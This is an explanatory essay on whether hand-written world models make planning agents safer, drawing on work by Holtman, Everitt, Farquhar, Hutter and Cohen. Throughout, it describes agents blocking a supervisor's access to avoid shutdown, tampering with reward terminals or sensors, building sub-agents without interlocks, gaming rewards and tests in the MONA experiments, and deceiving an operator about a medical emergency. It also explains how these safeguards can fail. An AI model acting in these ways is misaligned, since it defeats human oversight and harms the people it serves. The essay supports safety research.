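# Planning in Hand-Written World Models: Does It Make AI Agents Safer or Only More Brittle?

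## What does it mean to plan in a world model that people wrote?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a description of an environment used to predict the result of each action an agent could take. An agent plans by using the model to compare actions before it takes one. Some researchers want people to write part of the model by hand, because an agent cannot pursue a strategy that its model cannot represent. Others reply that any model simple enough for people to write will fail in the real world, or that a capable agent will outgrow it.

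Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives and react in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner". Early AI programs used hand-written models. In the late 1960s, for example, SHRDLU used one to answer questions about blocks on a table. These models did not scale to messier settings, and researchers now mostly train neural networks to build their own. The case for writing some of the model by hand again is partly that training leaves things out. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that learned models predict well but often leave out operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety constraints, which safety engineers have to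 reason about.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a loading bay to a row of shelves and earns one point for each parcel it delivers. A supervisor works in the next room, can enter the warehouse through a single door, and can press a stop button on the robot. Five variables describe the situation at any moment.

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Position | one of the squares on the warehouse floor |
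| Load | carrying a parcel, or empty |
| Door | clear or blocked |
| Supervisor | outside or inside |
| Mode | running or stopped |

The robot can move one square, pick up a parcel, set one down, or wait. It could physically set a parcel down in front of the door, which would keep the supervisor out and the deliveries going. Whether it would choose to do that depends on the model it plans in.

### States, actions and predicted reward

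The usual mathematical framework for such a problem is the Markov decision process. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is one complete setting of the variables, such as "at the loading bay, empty, door clear, supervisor outside, running". The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the points the agent earns for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state and action already contain everything from the past that helps to predict the next state. The table has no row for parcels delivered so far because that count doesn't affect what happens next.

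The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards and so acts as a soft horizon. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, a γ of 0.95 amounts to looking about two seconds ahead if each step lasts a tenth of a second. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

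A planner scores an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action is likely to lead:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s′ onwards. The planner computes Q for each available action and picks the action with the highest value. It can find V by starting at the horizon, where no decisions remain, and working backwards one step at a time.

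Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the method with a map of eight points, on which a planner searches for the lowest-cost route from point a to point h. (Minimising cost is equivalent to maximising reward.) From point e, moving directly to h costs 8, while a detour through f costs 7 (2 for the first move and 5 for the rest), so the planner takes the detour. Starting from a, it finds the detour only if it searches far enough ahead. The best route from a costs 19 with a horizon of three moves and 18 with a horizon of five. The map is the same in both cases, and the plan changes because someone chose a different horizon.

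Every term in the formula comes from the model, so the score is a prediction, and the robot's actual result depends on the real warehouse. Agents can also improve by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that this approach can work without a complete model.

Real agents also rarely see the whole state. A camera shows one aisle, and a picture of a door may match several places in the building. The agent can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Murphy warns that computing an exactly optimal policy from belief states is hopeless for most problems, so agents approximate.

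### Two ways to draw a model

With a hundred floor squares, the warehouse robot has 1,600 possible states, and a full table of transition probabilities would need more than two and a half million entries for each action. A Bayesian network avoids most of these entries. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between them that never form a loop. Each node has a table or function that gives the variable's probabilities for any values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the probabilities from each node gives the probability of any combination of values. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) introduces the idea with a dice game, in which arrows run from a green die and a red die to a node for the score. Three short functions, one for each node, are enough to work out the chance of any result, including the 1 in 36 chance of scoring 12.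 In the warehouse, the door's next value depends on its present value and on what the robot does in front of it, so its table can leave out nearly everything else.

An arrow in a causal graph means that one variable affects another, whereas an arrow in a Bayesian network may record only a statistical dependence. People can therefore use a causal graph to ask what would happen if someone intervened. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. In the formal version, a structural causal model, a function computes each variable from its parents and a random term for everything left unmodelled. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. A record of past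 accidents may show that collisions and fog go together, but working out what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility drops takes a causal model. Everitt and colleagues also mark which nodes are the agent's decisions and which are its rewards, and call the result a causal influence diagram. In the warehouse, such a diagram would contain a path from the robot's action to the door, then to the supervisor, the robot's mode, and finally the parcels it delivers.

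### What people can fix, and what is left to learn

Hand-written structure can enter a model at several points.

- **Variables.** Gammelli and colleagues observe that software for a car in city traffic may need only position, orientation and velocity, while a racing car also needs its tyres and suspension. The things and properties that a model's variables can represent make up its ontology.
- **Causal links.** Designers can draw an arrow, or refuse to draw one. Without an arrow from the door to the supervisor, the model treats a blocked door as no obstacle to anybody.
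- **Dynamics.** People can write the function at a node themselves, for example the rule that a stopped robot stays where it is.
- **Horizon.** Holtman describes an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so that it never invests in anything that pays off later than that.
- **The boundary between agent and world.** Holtman puts the sensors and motors in the environment and treats only the computing core as the agent. A designer of the warehouse robot has to decide the same question for its arm, its battery and its stop button.

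In Holtman's designs, people draw the diagram, and a learning system fills in the rest by turning the record of past observations into a function that predicts the next state. The warehouse robot could learn how often the supervisor comes in, or which squares are slippery. It could not learn about forklifts, because none of its five variables can represent one. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its adjustable parts matches the real world, and more data does not fix this problem.

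Some mismatches are deliberate. Holtman separates the "learning world", in which the agent acts, from the "planning world", in which it plans, and makes the planning world inaccurate as a safety measure. A planning model in this sense is the model an agent uses to choose its actions. It need not be the agent's best account of reality, so a difference between the two is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

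### Hand-written and readable are different things

A human-legible model is one that people can read and check, whoever or whatever wrote it. A model that people wrote may still be hard to read. The diagrams for Holtman's agents are hand-drawn, but Holtman allows the learned function inside to be almost a black box. An inspector could see that the robot's action affects the door but not how. Size can also make a model hard to read, since a simulator that forty engineers wrote over ten years may be too much for any one person to understand.

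A world model can be readable even if no person wrote it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, meaning code that includes random choices. These programs may be readable by default because language models learn from code that people wrote. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be making the models predict accurately. They propose using language models because they doubt that people can write good enough models of human users, the world economy or ecosystems without help, though engineers have done so for aircraft controllers.

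Arguments about safety rely on people being able either to control the model's structure or to read the model. People need control over the structure to keep a dangerous strategy out of an agent's search, and they need a readable model to spot a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out.

### Planners and checkers

A world model can also be used either to plan or to check. A planner searches inside the model for the best action, while a checker uses it only to test actions proposed by another system, which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

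Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a checker they call a shield. It requires a coarse model of the environment and a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, such as a rule that a water tank must never hold less than a litre. An algorithm uses the model and the specification to work out in advance which actions are safe in which states. The shield can then give the learning agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Neither method requires knowledge of how the learner works.

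It does have to look ahead. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield must make it brake long before the edge, because past a certain point no action can prevent the fall. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game, finds every state from which that opponent could force an accident, and avoids those states. The model is nondeterministic, meaning that it lists what might happen without attaching probabilities, so a plan has to be safe in every listed case. The coarse model may ignore a lot of detail, but it must not rule out anything the real environment can do.

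Leaving the door out of the model has opposite effects in planning and checking. A planner whose model has no door won't block it on purpose, though it may still put a parcel there by accident. A checker with the same omission will approve another system's plan to block the door, because none of its variables track whether the door is blocked. So we need to know what a model is for as well as how detailed it is.

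### When the model is wrong

Suppose someone leaves a pallet in an aisle and the robot's model has no way to represent pallets. The robot may detect that its wheels are turning while its position stays the same, and stop until a person comes. It may keep choosing the same blocked route and deliver nothing all afternoon. Or it may shove the pallet into the supervisor, who is kneeling behind it. All three are brittle failures, in the sense that the system broke down in a situation its designers did not foresee. Critics who call hand-written models brittle may mean any of them, but only the last endangers the supervisor.

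Stopping takes design work too. The system has to compare its predictions with sensor readings and have a response ready when they disagree. Zou makes a similar point about a self-driving car that engineers validated for certain conditions. Once on the road, the car must keep determining whether those conditions still hold and, if they don't, what that means for safety. Designers also have to choose the response. In Holtman's simplest version, the agent does nothing from that moment on, though Holtman adds that a more advanced design might follow a prepared shutdown procedure. Doing nothing is usually safe for a warehouse robot, unless it is blocking a doorway, but a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air falls.

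## Can leaving something out of the model remove a dangerous strategy?

The warehouse robot could keep its supervisor out by putting a parcel in front of the door. Its designers could subtract points for a blocked door, but the robot might find another way to keep working that they hadn't thought to penalize. They could instead have it plan in a model where nothing it does affects whether the supervisor stops it. The robot would then have no reason to prevent a stop, even by a method nobody foresaw.

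This approach does not require anyone to recognise a bad strategy, or the planner to be weak. A better planner finds plans that score higher in the model, and in this model preventing a stop never raises the score. Holtman expects any goal people write for a very capable agent to be slightly wrong, so the agent could achieve it perfectly and still do great harm. For some variables, people could hardly write a goal at all. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of a content recommender. They would rather make sure that it has no reason to change its users' preferences, because it is hard to specify what those preferences ought to be.

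### Finding the incentive in a diagram

An instrumental incentive is a reason to influence something only because doing so helps to reach the goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that in a causal influence diagram with one decision, an agent can have an instrumental incentive over a variable X only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the reward, so the agent gains nothing by controlling X. If the path exists, whether the agent has the incentive depends on the diagram's probabilities and reward values. The one decision may be the choice of a whole policy, so the criterion also covers a shift of hundreds of moves.

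In the warehouse diagram, such a path runs through the door. Suppose the robot delivers five parcels in each half of a shift, and there is a 0.3 chance that the supervisor comes in halfway through and stops it for the rest of the shift. A robot that works normally averages 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 parcels. If it blocks the door, it delivers one fewer parcel in the first half but is certain to work the second, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9. A robot that plans in the full model therefore blocks the door.

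Now the designers delete the arrow from the door to the supervisor. The supervisor in the model still stops the robot three times in ten, but blocking the door no longer changes that. Blocking scores 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.5, against 8.5 for working normally, so the robot leaves the door alone. More generally, if the chance of a stop is p and blocking takes the time needed for c parcels, blocking scores higher than working normally in the full model whenever c is less than 5p. In the edited model, it always scores c lower.

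Formally, an agent has an instrumental incentive over X if the expected reward from its best plan would change if X alone behaved as though the agent had acted differently. In the full model, the robot's best plan is to block the door, with an expected 9 parcels. If it spent the same time on this plan but the door stayed clear, it would expect only 7.5, so the plan is worthwhile only because it blocks the door. In the edited model, the best plan is to work normally. The robot would still expect 8.5 parcels if the door jammed by itself, so it has no instrumental incentive over the door.

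Everitt and colleagues use the criterion to redesign their recommender, which could gain clicks by changing the user's opinions. They would reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would no longer affect the reward, but the system would still have a reason to pick posts the user likes. They acknowledge that the criterion does not show how strong an incentive is, and that designers have to know the real causal links before they can draw the diagram.

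### What the cut costs

Suppose parking in the doorway between trips saves enough time in the first half for one extra parcel. It also shuts the supervisor out. The table gives the expected number of parcels for each plan.

| Plan | Full model | Link from door to supervisor cut |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Block the door with a parcel | 9 | 7.5 |
| Park in the doorway | 11 | 9.5 |

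The robot with the cut link parks in the doorway to save time, but this locks the supervisor out just as effectively as if the robot had intended to.

The robot with the full model also parks in the doorway, so the cut did not cause this behaviour, but it does make the behaviour harder to correct. Suppose the designers subtract four points whenever the robot shuts the supervisor out. In the full model, the score for parking drops to 7 and the robot goes back to working normally. In the edited model, no action can shut the supervisor out, so the penalty never applies and the robot keeps parking in the doorway. Leaving an effect out of the model removes the robot's reason to avoid it as well as its reason to seek it. The designers could penalise parking in the doorway directly, but only if they had thought of it, and the cut was supposed to remove the need to foresee such strategies.

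Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition. A related paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for the wider case in which an agent will affect something whether or not that helps it. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raised the objection to the redesigned recommender. If a user's opinions and the system's reward are statistically dependent, the system may push opinions in a consistent direction without having any incentive to. The developers of the diagrams agreed in reply that an agent may still influence a variable it has no incentive to control.

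### Holtman's planning worlds

The warehouse example has one decision and a fixed model. Holtman applies the same kind of edit to agents that learn while they act. Each agent goes back and forth between its learning world and its planning world:

1. In the learning world, the agent acts and adds what it observes to its record.
2. The learning system uses the record to update its prediction function.
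3. The agent builds a planning world that starts from the present state and uses this function to predict what follows.
4. It finds the policy that earns the most reward in the planning world and takes that policy's first action in the learning world.

People write the reward function and the diagrams for both worlds. Holtman assumes "reasonable learning", which means that after some time the predictions are close enough to the real environment by a standard the designers choose. Holtman calls an agent a factual planner if its planning world is as accurate as the agent can make it, and a counterfactual planner if people have deliberately made its planning world wrong.

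The simplest counterfactual planner is the agent with a fixed horizon. Its actions are easier to interpret because it never starts long projects, and mistakes in the reward function about the distant future matter less. Holtman adds that people could exploit this short-sightedness if they ever had to fight the agent. In the warehouse, a robot that plans only to the end of the first half has no reason to block the door, since blocking gives it 4 parcels instead of 5. It would still park in the doorway, which gives it 6.

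A second design has three safety interlocks, which stop the agent when someone presses a stop button, when a time limit runs out, or when the reward it expects in its planning world rises above a ceiling. The ceiling is there because a sudden rise may mean that the agent is becoming too powerful for people to oversee. All three interlocks work in the learning world, but the planning world leaves them out, so pressing the button there does not stop the agent. The agent therefore has no direct reason to protect itself from the button.

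In the warehouse example, Holtman's method cuts the link from the supervisor to the robot's mode. The robot then expects to finish every shift, so working normally scores 10, while blocking the door scores 9. This cut works against more strategies than the cut at the door, because distracting the supervisor or hiding the button would not gain the robot any working time either. But a robot that never expects to be stopped has no reason to deliver urgent parcels first in case it is stopped.

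Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the interlocks stand between it and its goal, saying that this confuses the planning world with the real one. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and the real agent just carries out the actions that planning produces. This argument is sound as long as nothing else in the system is pursuing the reward in the real world.

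Holtman identifies a way the button could still affect the agent's plans. Suppose the agent is rewarded for making paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. If it predicts people well, it may predict that threats work better once nobody can reach the button. It would then have a reason to block access because of how people react, even though the button does nothing in the planning world. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive. The agent might also build a second agent to help with its work, and would have no reason to give it any interlocks. Pressing the button would then stop only the first agent. Holtman describes this problem as unsolved, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms because none can reduce the risk to zero.

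The third design has an input terminal through which people can correct the reward function while the agent runs. A factual planner with such a terminal is dangerous. In Holtman's example, one action makes ten paperclips and another types in a new reward function that pays out a 1 followed by ten thousand zeros. The factual planner chooses to type, and it would fight for control of the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the counterfactual version, Holtman redraws the arrows so that the planning world scores every future step with the reward function currently in the terminal. The agent then gains nothing by changing the terminal, so it makes paperclips. When people enter a correction, the agent uses it the next time it plans.

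However, this edit removes only the agent's interest in the terminal's signal. The agent may still take the terminal apart for scrap metal, much as the robot parks in the doorway to save time. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping cheaper metal nearby. The computer that runs the agent needs separate protection. The edit can also make people in the planning world behave strangely. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, these people attacked the agent because their terminal did not work, so the agent planned for a conflict that the edit had caused.

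### Asking what would have happened anyway

Holtman's terminal keeps its present setting throughout the plan. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalize this. They call part of the environment "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to write and deliberate manipulation of it could easily do harm. The agent scores each action by its effects on everything else, with the delicate part set to the values it would have had under some default action. They call this score a path-specific objective because it counts only effects along permitted paths in the diagram. Designers can estimate the default values by simulating a policy they trust or by using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or they can hold it at its present value.

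In the first demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the short route whatever it does, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route.

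Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that this is often what designers want. In the warehouse it could be a problem, because if the robot accidentally drops a parcel in front of the door, it will leave the parcel there. Clearing the door takes time and, in the robot's planning model, changes nothing.

The second demonstration is a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the change in them with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some change. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its ordinary behaviour does little damage to the delicate part, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand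 pressure from many sides, but that stability is hard to prove. The default values are also hard to obtain. Experiments alone cannot establish them beyond a single time step, so designers need a good simulator or further assumptions.

### Limiting foresight instead of the model

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on language models. They left the agent's knowledge of the world unchanged and limited how far ahead it was trained to seek reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. MONA trains each step only on its own immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later. Using the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, they proved that such an agent has an incentive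 to control the present state, reward and approval, but none to control later states or rewards.

The researchers wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the applications so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

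Under ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4 and hardly ever triggered the penalty. It had learned to describe applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality, and to base its decision on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent received the same rewards and scored about 0.4 both before and after the change.

In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that earned points for passing them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward, but its programs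 did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated results from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training stopped it from doing so, which shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

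The approval scores in that environment came from a perfect solution to the task, which real overseers would not have. Heath replaced them with scores from simple learned classifiers. The best agent still never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

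Cutting the door link from the model makes the robot wrong about one fact and leaves the rest of its foresight intact. A MONA robot could still know what a blocked door does, but its training would give it no credit for the second half of the shift. If each half counts as one step, blocking the door earns 4 points, working normally earns 5, and parking in the doorway earns 6. An overseer who sees that parking there will lock the supervisor out can take off two points, and the robot stops doing it. MONA therefore lets an overseer discourage a side effect, provided the overseer notices it. However, the agent learns only the long-term strategies that its overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's Move 37, a winning move in the game of Go that experts first took for a blunder.

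Short foresight also does not prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot that learned to please its reward model with habits such as stacking several questions in one reply. It learned some of the same tricks whether its training covered single replies or whole conversations. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, by hard-coding the answers or exploiting the tests themselves. This cheating makes reward hacking a more pressing problem,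 but MONA does not address hard-coding.

### What has to hold

An edited model removes an incentive only if the system does all of its optimising inside that model. Suppose a company runs a hundred robots that plan with the door link cut, and each month it copies the settings of the twenty that delivered the most parcels to the twenty that delivered the fewest. Robots that park in the doorway deliver more, partly because nobody can stop them, so their settings spread even though no robot is trying to keep the supervisor out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem in population-based training, which trains many systems in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This outer process can select systems that raise their scores by changing their environment.

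The learned parts of the model must also not restore the deleted link. Suppose the designers delete the arrow from the door to the supervisor but let the robot learn how the supervisor's visits depend on its own position. In the recorded data, the supervisor never comes in while the robot is parked in the doorway. Once the robot learns this, parking there scores 5 + 5 = 10 even if it saves no time, while working normally scores 8.5, so the robot again has a reason to shut the supervisor out. The redesigned recommender has the same weakness. If its model of the user learns from clicks that earlier posts had already influenced, the effect of changing the user's opinions gets back into the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training that model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

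In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that a link that had been cut came back when they replaced the overseer's prediction with a test. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from the agent's summary, and the result became the approval score. The agent was still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone because the frozen copy responded to it. The researchers concluded that approval has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

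For path-specific objectives, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt require the value used for the delicate part not to depend on anything the agent's action affects. In the warehouse, this means the robot cannot use its own position, its load or the door to predict when the supervisor will come in. It would also have to ignore useful patterns, such as the supervisor coming in more often after the robot drops a parcel.

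## What happens when the model leaves out the agent itself?

None of the five variables in the warehouse robot's model describes the computer that chooses the robot's actions. Most planning models share this omission. In these models, the agent is outside the world and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but is not part of the game. A real robot is part of the world it acts on, since its computer sits in the same warehouse as the parcels and a falling parcel can break it.

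### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent. It considers every computer program that could be producing its experience. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has seen so far and gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. At step k, with the horizon at step m, AIXI takes the action

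a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The argmax picks the current action, and each max picks a later one. Each Σ to the left of the bracket sums over the observations and rewards that might come next, and the last Σ adds up the weights of the programs that fit the whole sequence. No computer can do this calculation exactly.

AIXI's formula separates the agent from its environment in two places. Each program receives AIXI's actions as input, so it doesn't have to predict them. The max at every later step assumes that AIXI will still be there and will choose as well as it does now. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as an agent whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite.

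### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI cannot represent an event in the world that changes its own computations, so it has no reason to avoid one.

An agent that is missing from its own model has no reason to prevent changes to its software. Suppose a warehouse robot's computer sits in a cabinet in one of the aisles and controls the wheels by radio. If the supervisor opens the cabinet to replace the software, the robot won't interfere, because in its model the cabinet has nothing to do with its deliveries. But if the cabinet stands on the shortest route to the shelves, the robot may ram it out of the way. The same gap in the model makes the robot easy to correct and liable to wreck itself. The wreck could also be dangerous, since the cabinet might hold the software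 that makes the stop button work.

AIXI could learn part of what is missing. Some of its programs predict a blank screen and no further reward once an anvil has fallen, and an agent that gave them enough weight would leave anvils alone. But the clearest evidence for those programs comes when the anvil falls. *The Problem with AIXI* considers a long training phase in which people make many small, survivable changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that the agent's right arm slows down. AIXI can represent a slow arm, because that changes what its actions achieve, but it cannot represent damage that makes it choose badly, because the formula assumes the best choice at every later step.

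Giving the agent a more realistic model may not help. *AIXI and Existential Despair* considers an agent that is unsure whether its outputs control anything. If they don't, every choice is equally good, so this possibility doesn't affect its decision. The agent therefore acts on the model in which its outputs matter regardless of what happens to its hardware, and is as self-destructive as before.

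### Guarding the computer

Holtman's planners have a similar blind spot. An accurate planning world may contain the agent's computer as a physical object, but damage to that object does not change how the planning world's agent chooses actions. That agent is mostly indifferent to whatever lies between the computer's input and output registers.

The agent has an incentive to control the computer's input registers. In Holtman's example, a sensor counts paperclips and sends the total to these registers, and the reward is whatever number arrives. The agent can raise that number by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or changing the registers directly. Changing the registers could damage everything else in the computer, including the safety interlocks.

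Holtman proposes several defences. One is to cap the reward at, say, 5,000 paperclips per time step, so that tampering can never gain more than some total B. Another is to put burglar alarms around the sensor and the computer and subtract a large penalty whenever one goes off. Suppose the penalty is 200 times B, and the agent has a tampering plan with a 99% chance of escaping the alarms. The plan gains at most B, but its expected penalty is 0.01 × 200B = 2B, so the agent expects a higher total reward from making paperclips.

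A penalty that large makes the agent careful around its own hardware, but it also gives the agent a reason to defend the alarmed zones, which brings back some of the self-protection that the omission had removed. Holtman warns that the agent may divert resources into defences that endanger bystanders. His alternative is a honeypot, a button that gives more reward than B and is less protected than the computer. An agent that finds an easy way past the alarms should press the button first, which shuts the agent down. All of these measures depend on how accurately the agent's learned model predicts the alarms and the computer, and Holtman accepts that some risk remains.

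Protecting the computer also doesn't solve what Holtman calls the sub-agent problem, the risk that the agent builds a second agent without interlocks. The ceiling on expected reward helps a little, because it applies to what the two agents could achieve together. The interlock stops the work if the forecast passes the ceiling while the second agent is still being built, but once that agent is finished, it is too late for the interlock to stop it.

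### An agent in a sealed room

Holtman guards the computer from the agent. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead try to build a physical boundary that matches the one in the model. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A button opens the only door, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The agent tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode.

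The agent receives all the reward it is trying to maximise before anything it says can affect the outside world, so taking over a power station would gain it no more reward. In the causal diagram of the set-up, no path runs from the agent's action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

The agent has to learn its world model, and the model it learns may not match the diagram. Suppose the computer stores each reward in a memory cell. One model predicts the reward that the operator types, and another predicts the number that the cell will eventually hold. If nobody ever tampers with the cell, both models fit the past data equally well. But an agent that planned with the second model might trick the operator into setting off events outside that lead someone to overwrite the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself show that an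 agent will behave well.

The proposed remedy is a prior, the weights the agent gives to models before seeing any evidence. Each model is a program that can use only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, during an episode, but any number between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs three extra cells starts with a thousandth of the weight. To predict the overwritten cell, a program has to work out events outside while the episode is still running. A program can save memory during the episode by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. An agent that plans with such a program has no reason to influence the outside world.

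Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent always plans in a benign model. The proof combines three statements:

1. The model that the agent considers most probable eventually becomes accurate about the results of what the agent actually does.
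2. With a small enough β, the agent very probably stops using models that need more memory than the true one.
3. Every accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.

Cohen and colleagues prove the first two statements and assume the third, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from watching, which happens less and less often. The proofs require the true world to be among the agent's models, so the agent has to be able to simulate everything. The researchers call the design "wildly intractable", but they hope its safety features will carry over to agents people can build.

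### Does the room hold?

The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that agents scoring above the median on OpenAI Gym, a public leaderboard of simple tasks, used more memory in larger environments. They offer this as a proof of concept, but it compares agents on different tasks, while the assumption is about different models of the same room.

Cohen also posted the work to a forum and offered prizes for criticism. Most of the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* concern an earlier prior, which penalised computing time instead of memory, but two also apply to the new assumption. One commenter argued that the operator thinks about what will happen after leaving the room, so a model may have to simulate some of the outside world just to predict the operator. The extra penalty on a dangerous model would then be smaller than it seems. Cohen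 replied that some of this simulation might be useful for predicting the operator, but not all of it, so the dangerous model would still be penalised more.

The other comment describes a model that saves computation by predicting no reward for actions it is not steering the agent towards. Cohen answered that the penalty counted only the computation for actions the agent takes. That answer is harder to apply to the published version, where one memory limit covers every action the agent might take. The true model has to make accurate predictions for all of them, so a model that is inaccurate about the actions the agent doesn't try could need less memory and still be dangerous.

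The agent also has an incentive to influence the operator, who is inside the room. Wei Dai pointed out that if the operator asks whether their symptoms need emergency treatment, the agent does better by answering no even when the truth is yes, because a yes would make the operator leave and end the rewards. Letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode would remove this incentive, but the agent would still have an incentive to persuade the operator to give the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues regard a deceived operator as a failure that people can survive and learn from, since the agent has no plans for the outside world. Dai worried that an operator might leave with bad but very persuasive ideas and spread them, even though the agent had no interest in that. Repeated adjustments after failures would also give the agent more chances to hit on a catastrophic form of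 persuasion.

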